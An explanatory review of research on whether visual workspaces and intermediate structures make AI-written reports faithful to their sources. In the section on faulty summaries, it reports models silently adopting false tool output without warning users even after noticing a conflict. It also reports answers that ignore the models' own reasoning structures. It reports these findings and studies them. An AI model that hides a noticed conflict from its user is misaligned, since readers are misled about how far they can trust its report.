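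In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in exam questions with pictures of them. All 42 models they tested scored worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

The exact sizes of the gaps depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered it correctly as text and it met other conditions. When they used GPT-5 mini for part of the selection instead, the smallest gap rose from 4.2 points to 7.7, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

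Hua and colleagues also replaced words with images of the same words in print, and the gap was much smaller. Most of the loss therefore came from recognising objects. That is encouraging for an analyst's board, which is mostly printed text.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied printed text in more detail in *Reading, Not Thinking*. On four sets of exam and mathematics questions, GPT-5.2 scored within 1.4 points of its text result when the whole question was an image. Some smaller models did far worse with images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.6% of the mathematics questions correctly when they were given as text and 30.7% when they were given as images.

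The model had little trouble reading the images, though. It scored 94.8% when the researchers had it transcribe each image and then answer from its transcript in a separate step. When given an image, most of the models wrote much shorter answers and skipped the working. This fits the theory that written steps supply computation, and it means that a poor result with a picture doesn't always show that the model misread the picture. Changing the font also moved accuracy by up to 38 points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, even though two of the models could transcribe it with few errors.

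In one test, models answered questions about real scientific papers, using either the text or images of the pages. GPT-5.2 got 77.3% right with images and 51.9% with text, and the four other models tested also did better with images. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on many PDF files had prepared the models for such pages. But they made images only of the relevant pages. If the text version contained more of the paper, the images also had the advantage of leaving out irrelevant material, like the filter that helped GPT-4o with the Crescent. On questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with images (94.0%) than with text (97.5%).

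### Reading links and positions

For a board's layout to help, a model must read the cards and also see which ones are close together and which are connected by lines.

Models often guessed when asked how the items in a diagram were related. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) drew simple diagrams of random items joined by arrows. GPT-4o identified 99% of the text labels but correctly answered only 77% of questions, both on which items were connected and on which item was to the left or right of another. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o did better when the connected items had related meanings.

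The researchers then asked GPT-4o two questions about a food web diagram, first with its original arrows, then with no arrows, and then with random ones. GPT-4o gave the same answers each time, presumably because its training had already covered which animals eat which. The test used only one diagram, but the same behavior would be a serious problem on an analyst's board, where a model might connect a carpet seller with a carpet order because the link is plausible, whether or not the analyst drew one.

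In other tests of models from about that time, links were also the weak point. *FlowExtract* (2026) describes an evaluation on 13,858 flowcharts in which models found the boxes and text reasonably well, but no model's F1 score for the connections reached 0.30. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), models were close to chance at identifying the direction of arrows. When the researchers examined the networks' internal vectors for flowcharts, they could detect the direction in the middle layers but not in the last one, so the models had encoded the information but failed to use it.

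One possible remedy is to have the model convert the picture to text first. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 240 flowcharts, using the open model Qwen3.5-122B with its reasoning mode switched off.

| What the model received | All 720 questions | Without 124 unfair questions |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 27–29% | 33–35% |
| Text that the model had extracted from the image | 23% | 28% |
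| Text from the file that produced the image | 87% | 85% |

The last column leaves out questions whose expected answer was the label "connectedTo", because the images didn't have to show that label and the model couldn't fairly be expected to produce it. Without these questions, the gap between the image and the source text is still about 50 points. Some of this gap may come from the format, because the extracted text and the source text listed the links differently.

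The extracted text was usually valid but often wrong about the links. Having the model repair invalid extractions raised the share of usable ones from 82% to 99% but improved accuracy by less than one point. The accuracy gap between extracted text and source text was 39 points for charts with up to ten boxes and 85 points for those with 21 to 40. A board with 23 reports would fall in the second group. However, on flowcharts and circuit diagrams that the researchers generated themselves, the same repairs brought accuracy with extracted text close to accuracy with the image, and both were nearly 100%.

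For a Miro board, it is better to export the links from the software, as Tang and colleagues did for the Crescent, than to have a model read them from a screenshot.

The strongest model of late 2026 reads pictures much better than these results suggest. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five competitors on 55 benchmarks and took its human scores from the benchmarks' own reports.

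| | GPT-6 Astra | Range of the other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.5–91.7 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 57.6–67.5 | 87.0 |

All six models do better than people on documents and charts, and Astra matches people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, which reading a board requires. Reading a board is therefore no longer a general weakness of models, though other recent models are less reliable. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists September 2026 scores from PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills. On relations between things in an image, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 58.5%.

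Rasheed and colleagues didn't compare pictures with equivalent text. Even a model that reads a board as well as a person does may gain no more from the board than from a list.

### Drawing while reasoning

People also draw to solve problems stated in words. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) similarly had models draw their intermediate steps, then gave them back the images. They chose questions in words that people easily answer by picturing something. On some sets of these questions, GPT-4o failed badly with ordinary chain of thought, and on more than one set it got every question wrong. Drawing raised its accuracy on these sets to as high as 92%.

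*Visual Sketchpad* (2024) describes a procedure for problems that include images. The model writes a plan, then a short program that produces the sketch. The computer runs the program and adds the sketch to the model's input, and the model then either draws more or answers. The software also supplies specialised tools, such as one that estimates how far away things are.

Programs draw exactly what the code specifies, but they can't easily show a room from another angle. Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Image Generation*, therefore let models call an image generator and describe the picture they wanted. They tested this on six visual tasks. In one, the model had to follow dashed lines from numbers to letters, and it could have the generator redraw them as solid lines. Accuracy on this task rose from 47% to 71% for GPT-5, from 71% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro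 and from 36% to 76% for Qwen3.5-27B. Results got worse on all six tasks when the researchers removed only the image generator, so the pictures did contribute.

Much of the benefit depended on people telling the model what to draw. The table shows Gemini's results on five of the tasks.

| Task | No drawing | Drawing without instructions on what to draw | Drawing with the researchers' strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
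| Following dashed lines | 70.7% | 72.8% | 91.0% |
| Predicting which object another will hit | 60.3% | 60.0% | 69.7% |
| Combining two views of a room | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.0% |
| Judging which point is closer | 91.7% | 90.3% | 94.6% |
| Counting partly hidden objects (error, so lower is better) | 8.9% | 12.1% | 7.1% |

Without a strategy, the image generator barely helped and made counting worse. Models could find good strategies by trial and error, and Gemini reached 87% on the dashed lines this way. But the search cost about $214 per task and needed practice problems with known answers, which an analyst rarely has.

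On the task with two views of a room, some of the gain from drawing came from extra computation. The researchers had the generator draw ten versions and a model pick the best. When the models without drawings answered 20 times and took a majority vote, the advantage of drawing shrank for Gemini and disappeared for Qwen, though not for GPT-5.

Singhi and colleagues checked 120 of the drawings and found that 25% did not match the model's instructions. The final answer was right 87% of the time after a correct drawing and 43% of the time after an incorrect one, although harder problems may produce more errors in both drawings and answers. Image generators can also make unrequested changes. When Rasheed and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra use an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five and the words on a banner changed. If a model redrew an analyst's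 board this way, a name or date could change without anyone noticing. A program that places the original text on cards avoids that risk.

Some newer models can generate images in the middle of their reasoning. *Visual Planning* (2025) takes this furthest, with a model that plans routes using only pictures, each showing the next step. On mazes and similar grids, its rate of exactly correct solutions was 27% higher than that of a model trained to reason in text. However, *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) cites work by Dao and Vu as evidence that models can solve mazes adequately without visual steps, so even for mazes the pictures may be helpful but not necessary.

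Results elsewhere are mixed. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports that a model which alternates between text and images set new records on a visual reasoning benchmark. In geometry, *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) found that learning to draw while solving problems often made models worse at solving them, and attributes this to training that rewarded the form of drawing instead of its usefulness. *Oddin* (2026) also notes that intermediate images don't always help. Its method replaces each image with a few internal vectors, which should save computation but leaves nothing for an analyst to inspect.

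None of these drawing experiments measures whether source documents support the claims in a model's report. The gains come from tracing lines, predicting movement, completing puzzles and finding routes. The answers in those tasks depend on where things are, unlike the answer to whether a payment was for explosives.

### Pages stored as pictures

Developers sometimes turn text into images for a different reason, to save space in the context window. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) showed that a model could recover more than ten tokens of text from each image token. *LatentPress* (2026) describes how this works for long documents. A program prints the text on page images, DeepSeek-OCR turns each page into about 111 tokens and reads the text back, and a separate language model answers questions from the recovered text. The page tokens contain about 6.5 times less data than the original text tokens.

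The accuracy can drop suddenly when the pages hold too much. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) follows one example with DeepSeek-OCR in a mode that, according to *LatentPress*, uses 256 tokens per page:

| Tokens of text on the page | Text tokens per image token | What the model read back |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10 | Almost everything, with one name wrong |
| 3,000 | 12 | An opening with an invented half-sentence |
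| 3,500 | 14 | Entirely invented text |
| 8,500 | 33 | Meaningless formatting code |

The middle rows are the most worrying for faithfulness, because a reader could mistake the invented text for a real passage. Even the best result had "Yingxiu" in place of "Xingfu", an error that would matter in a case that depends on names. The DeepSeek-OCR paper says that reading text back isn't enough to validate the idea, and describes planned tests of whether models can find and use particular facts in compressed pages.

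A stored page has the same words in the same order as the text, and nobody has grouped, linked or selected anything, so it is not a workspace in the way an analyst's board is. In Larkin and Simon's terms, it makes no inference easier to draw. It could help indirectly by letting a model take in more documents at once, but the Crescent is small enough that a model doesn't need that help.

### What a layout could add to a list

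*MindCube* (2025) comes closest to comparing a board with its serialised version. It tests whether a model can work out where things are in a scene after seeing it from a few viewpoints. It gave the model a map of the scene either as JSON, the format Tang and colleagues used for the Crescent board, or as a picture of a ten-by-ten grid. The model consistently did better with the picture.

However, the JSON for the map gives positions, whereas the JSON for the Crescent board names the groups outright. A picture should help most when the text leaves spatial relations implicit and the question depends on them. This might be true of a card that an analyst placed between two groups because she wasn't sure where it belonged. But she could attach a note with the words "either the train or the Stock Exchange", which would give the model more information than the card's position.

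A spatial layout can therefore help a model more than the text alone would, but the clear examples are problems about space. For reports based on documents, there is no comparable evidence that a picture of a board works better than a good list of its contents, and older or smaller models may well do worse with the picture. GPT-6 Astra reads layouts well enough that the picture might not hurt its performance much, but no one has tested whether the picture would make its reports more faithful.

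## What happens when the workspace contains errors

A workspace adds a step between the sources and the report. Errors can enter when someone builds the workspace and again when a model writes from it, and they may not be noticeable in the prose. Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, who built VIS-ReAct, caution that a flawed workspace can still lead to a plausible report.

### What an extra step costs

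Suppose a model writes from the workspace alone. Let *w* be the probability that the sources support an item in the workspace, and *f* the probability that a claim in the report accurately follows its item. Then

probability that the sources support the claim ≈ *w* × *f*

The workspace improves faithfulness only when *w* × *f* is greater than *d*, the probability of support when the model writes directly from the sources.

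If *w* and *f* are both 0.95, their product is 0.9025, so the sources would support about 90% of the model's claims. If they support 85% when the model writes directly, using the workspace would raise that share by about five percentage points. A model that already reaches 95% would lose about five. A workspace is therefore less likely to help a model that already writes accurately from the documents. Even a flawless workspace would leave the 95% model where it was, because 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

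The calculation assumes that each claim rests on one item. A sentence that combines three items can be right only if all three are, which gives 0.95³ × 0.95 = 81%. Direct writing gets harder when a sentence combines several facts, so *d* would fall too, though not necessarily by as much.

It also assumes that the model never recovers from a bad item, but models sometimes do recover from errors in their own reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length still reached the right answer after a detected failure 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles and 46% of the time on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. Those models still had access to the question, and a model that has only the workspace has much less information to help it correct an error.

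Errors also tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models tracking a changing situation made an error in 8.9% of steps that followed an error, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. The formula still holds as long as *f* describes only claims that rest on supported items. But clustering means that one misfiled card could make a whole paragraph wrong while the rest of the report stays accurate.

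If the sources stay in the context window, the earlier formula for a writer who uses both applies, with *w* × *f* in place of *w* and *b* again the share of claims taken from the workspace:

support = *b* × *w* × *f* + (1 − *b*) × *d*

With *b* at 0.8 and the same workspace as before, support is 89% when *d* is 85% and 91% when *d* is 95%. Support always lies between *w* × *f* and *d*, so keeping the sources reduces both the possible loss and the possible gain. To exceed both *w* × *f* and *d*, the model would have to compare the workspace with the sources and correct any discrepancies.

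### Changing the steps of written reasoning

To find out whether an answer depends on an intermediate step, researchers change the step and see whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) expresses this as a difference in log-probability:

dependence on a step = log P(answer | original steps) − log P(answer | steps with that one altered)

If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 80% to 40%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero.

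Early results suggested that a model's answer often depends on very little of its reasoning. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's chain of thought partway and made it answer immediately. The answer often stayed the same, especially with larger models.

A workspace has more structure than a chain of thought. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a workspace, using four tasks in which an intermediate structure fully determines the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry student by marking each rubric item true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum of the items. In the others, it answers sub-questions about a factual claim, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or traces a short program line by line.

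The researchers let each model produce its structure and answer, then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. The original material, such as the student's work, stayed in the prompt. The results are averages for the 12 open models they tested.

| Task | Answer matches the model's own structure | Answer matches the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with a rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
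| Checking a factual claim | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking a statement against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Tracing a program | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The middle column is more informative than the drop from the first column to the last, which Somov and colleagues emphasise. The last column requires both matches, so it cannot be higher than the first. The middle column shows that models followed an edited structure roughly a third to just over half of the time, so the structures influenced the answers without controlling them.

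When tracing a program, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but it followed the edited trace only 17% of the time. It apparently didn't need the trace as a workspace because it could work out the result from the program, which was still in the prompt.

That model was well protected against a false trace. If a report ignores the workspace entirely, its support is *d*, however bad the workspace is. But then inspecting the workspace doesn't reveal why the report reaches its conclusion. An analyst could check every group on a board, find them all correct, and still receive a report that puts the bomb on the wrong train. If she did find an error in a group, correcting it wouldn't improve the report, because the report lacks faithfulness of reasoning.

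Edits that introduced an error generally had a larger effect than edits that removed one. If this carries over to boards, an analyst who misfiles a card may do more damage than she can undo by moving it back. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could correct only structures the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder questions.

Telling models to trust the edited structure had inconsistent effects. With the strongest wording, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model passed both checks on 63% of the grading questions, up from 52%, but its pass rate on factual claims fell from 31% to 21%. Having software calculate the answer from the structure worked much better. The model then only had to copy the structure into a request, and the gap between the first and last columns in most cases shrank to under three percentage points.

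That makes an answer depend on the workspace, which is useful only if the workspace is right, since software will add up a rubric exactly even when the rubric is false. Software also can't calculate a report from a set of groups and notes. The experiment mostly used fairly small models, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Changing the pictures

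Most experiments of this kind on images use crops, which are enlarged parts of a picture that a model requests while answering a question about it. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the crops with parts of the image the model had not requested, and the accuracy of two models hardly changed. Errors planted in the models' written reasoning lowered accuracy much more. The researchers attribute this to training that rewarded the models for including crops, whether or not the crops showed anything useful.

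Other models do depend on their crops. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) gave six models random crops in place of the ones they requested. On a test of small details in large images, Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of that drop came from Mini-o3 requesting crops until it reached its limit, but its accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers made it answer. DeepEyes went from 83.3% to 83.8% with random crops and scored 83.3% with no crops at all, so crops had little effect on its accuracy.

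A model's drawing is more like a workspace than a crop is, because it can contain things that the original image doesn't. In *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models gave instructions for marking up a picture, such as drawing a line or highlighting an object, and a separate program carried them out and returned the result. In one condition, the program instead returned a natural-looking but wrong picture. The table shows accuracy on 1,200 visual problems.

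| Model | Written reasoning only | Instructions written but not carried out | Marked-up picture returned | Wrong picture returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Wrong pictures lowered accuracy for all four models, though ordinary pictures had barely helped them. Only o3 did better with ordinary pictures than with written reasoning, and by just 0.3 points. On problems about three-dimensional scenes, wrong pictures lowered accuracy by an average of nearly 14 points. Errors in a drawing can therefore reduce a model's accuracy even when good drawings don't improve it.

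Many changes in the answers also cancel out in the overall scores. When the pictures were wrong, each model changed between 33% and 54% of its answers, some from wrong to right. Models often answer a hard question differently on a second attempt, so the pictures may not have caused all of these changes.

The weak term in the formula was *w*. A judge model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the instructions targeted relevant evidence and how accurately the pictures matched them. The instructions averaged 0.96 to 0.99, but the pictures averaged only 0.59 to 0.63. The same problem appears when models generate images themselves. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that models often scored lower when they produced an image before answering than when they answered directly, because flawed images misled them.

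### When a summary contradicts its source

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, came closest to testing a report written from a faulty workspace alone. They asked 14 models to summarise three named documents at a time. The models never saw the documents, but could request a five-sentence summary of each from a second model. The researchers had prepared these summaries and replaced one main claim in each with a false one. In the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the false claim was that transformers use convolution instead of attention.

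The models repeated the false claim 40% of the time on average, with rates from 23% to 61%. They did so more often for papers published after their training data ended, when they had less knowledge to check the summary against. But even on items that a model had answered correctly without any summary, it adopted the false claim 27% of the time.

The 40% figure probably understates how much the models trusted what they read, because a model summarizing three documents can leave out a false claim without noticing that it is false. When Yang and colleagues had models answer questions about a long document using a second model's account of it, false claims made it into the answers 95% of the time.

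The students in Risko and colleagues' study were in a similar position. They had only memory to check their files against, and they usually accepted the word the researchers had secretly inserted. Their acceptance rates aren't comparable with the models', though, because the students judged every word while the models chose what to include.

Some models repeated an error even when a problem came up in their reasoning. In tests with altered web search results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes adopted a false answer. Of the available reasoning summaries from those runs, 63% mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across all the models, only 4% of final answers that adopted false results from web searches or calculations contained a warning.

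Stronger models also made these mistakes. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted plausible false search results about half the time. Results that gave the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, were less convincing, but the 14 models in the main test still accepted them in about 13% of cases.

Six of the models adopted false summaries at similar rates whether the summaries came from a second model (39%) or from the user (37%). An analyst's own mistakes may therefore pass into a report about as easily as a model's. Instructions to verify conflicting information lowered the adoption rate for false summaries from 39% to 35%. Telling models to compare the summaries with what they already knew lowered it to 29%, but also reduced accuracy from 68% to 64% when the summaries were correct.

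None of these models had the documents to consult. The models given edited rubrics and traces did have the original material, and they followed the edits only 30% to 58% of the time. This suggests that keeping the sources in context offers some protection. But those tasks had short inputs and a single answer, and a false link between two suspects could be much harder to notice among 40 reports.

### Whether people notice the errors

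A workspace might still be worthwhile if it helps a reader find mistakes the model misses. There is some good evidence that displays can do this, including a fair test of visual form.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, showed 204 people a model's reasoning either as text with headings and bullet points or as a graph of claims joined by lines showing support or objection. Both versions had the same content. Each person answered 15 puzzles, saw the model's reasoning after each answer, and could then change their answer. In five cases, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

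On logic puzzles in words, people who had the graph followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often (p = 0.033). All of this benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the difference was 20 points (p = 0.002). On puzzles made of abstract shapes, people corrected the model's errors 23 points less often with the graph than with text. Wang, Ma and colleagues think a graph suits verbal arguments because its lines correspond to logical steps, whereas checking a claim about shapes requires looking at the shapes.

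People were less satisfied with the graph for the verbal puzzles, even though it helped, and more satisfied with it for the visual puzzles, even though it hurt. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask users whether they found a workspace helpful.

For an earlier paper, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems and asked 125 people to find them.

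| Display | Accuracy in finding errors | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph did best, but it differed from plain text in several ways. All the interactive versions had a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity, and most showed one step at a time. Interactive text had these features without a graph and did 7 points better than plain text, so at most 5 points of the graph's 12-point lead over plain text came from the graph. Nine out of ten solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, which may also have made people more suspicious than usual.

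In both experiments, people checked whether reasoning was sound, and everything they needed was on the screen. To check a report against its sources, they also have to find the right passage. Coscia and Endert, in *VisPile*, describe a tool that helps analysts do this. Analysts drag documents into piles and ask a model to summarise a pile or answer questions about it. They can then press one of three buttons to check the response:

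- "Link" matches each sentence of the response with the most similar sentence in the pile and underlines both.
- "Extract" highlights people, places and other items in the response that also appear in a graph of facts from the documents.
- "Suggest" searches the whole collection and adds up to five documents related to the response.

"Suggest" helps catch omissions because it searches beyond the documents the analyst chose. "Link" finds similar sentences, but they may not support the statement being checked. A false statement that al-Hallak paid Harazi would match the sentence in which Harazi pays al-Hallak, so the analyst still has to read both. "Extract" can expose an invented name, but a model also built the graph of facts, so the text and the graph may contain the same mistake.

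Six intelligence analysts each spent an hour using VisPile to examine 845 news reports about a fictional kidnapping. Three used "Link" to check facts. One of them couldn't tell whether a fact was missing from the documents or the model had overlooked it, and used "Suggest" to look for it. Another analyst wanted to use what they called "features for not reading documents". Coscia and Endert didn't measure whether VisPile helped the analysts catch more errors, and they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old.

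### Links that nobody opens

People who use ordinary AI assistants rarely check the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that even ChatGPT's users, the most active of those studied, hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. Some assistants also draw mind maps of a user's documents, but there seem to be no published figures on whether people use the maps to check answers.

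Citations can reassure people who don't open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in a model's answers. Checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the model, though some still relied on it when they shouldn't have. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked citations trusted the answers less. When the citations were random, people who checked them trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

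The design of the display can change this behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026) put the evidence on the page where people judged claims, and about two-thirds of them opened every document. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. A board that shows the source passages beside the notes should therefore do better than one that only links to them.

How often readers check claims may matter more than how much the display helps them check. Suppose a report contains ten unsupported claims and the figures from the mathematics experiment apply. A reader who checks 12% of the claims would catch an average of 0.9 unsupported claims with plain text and 1.0 with a graph. A reader who checks two-thirds would catch 4.9 with text and 5.7 with a graph.

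The reader also has to check the report against the sources, not just the workspace. Suppose a report of 100 claims is written from a workspace alone, with *w* and *f* both at 0.95. About five claims will depart from the workspace, and about five more will accurately repeat a workspace item that the sources don't support. A reader who compares the report only with the workspace can find the first five but not the others, because they match it.

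A reader who catches and corrects every error makes the final report better, but this takes time and doesn't show that the workspace made the model write a better report. To avoid crediting the model with the reader's work, researchers testing workspaces would have to count the unsupported claims both before and after a person's corrections, and record how long the corrections took.
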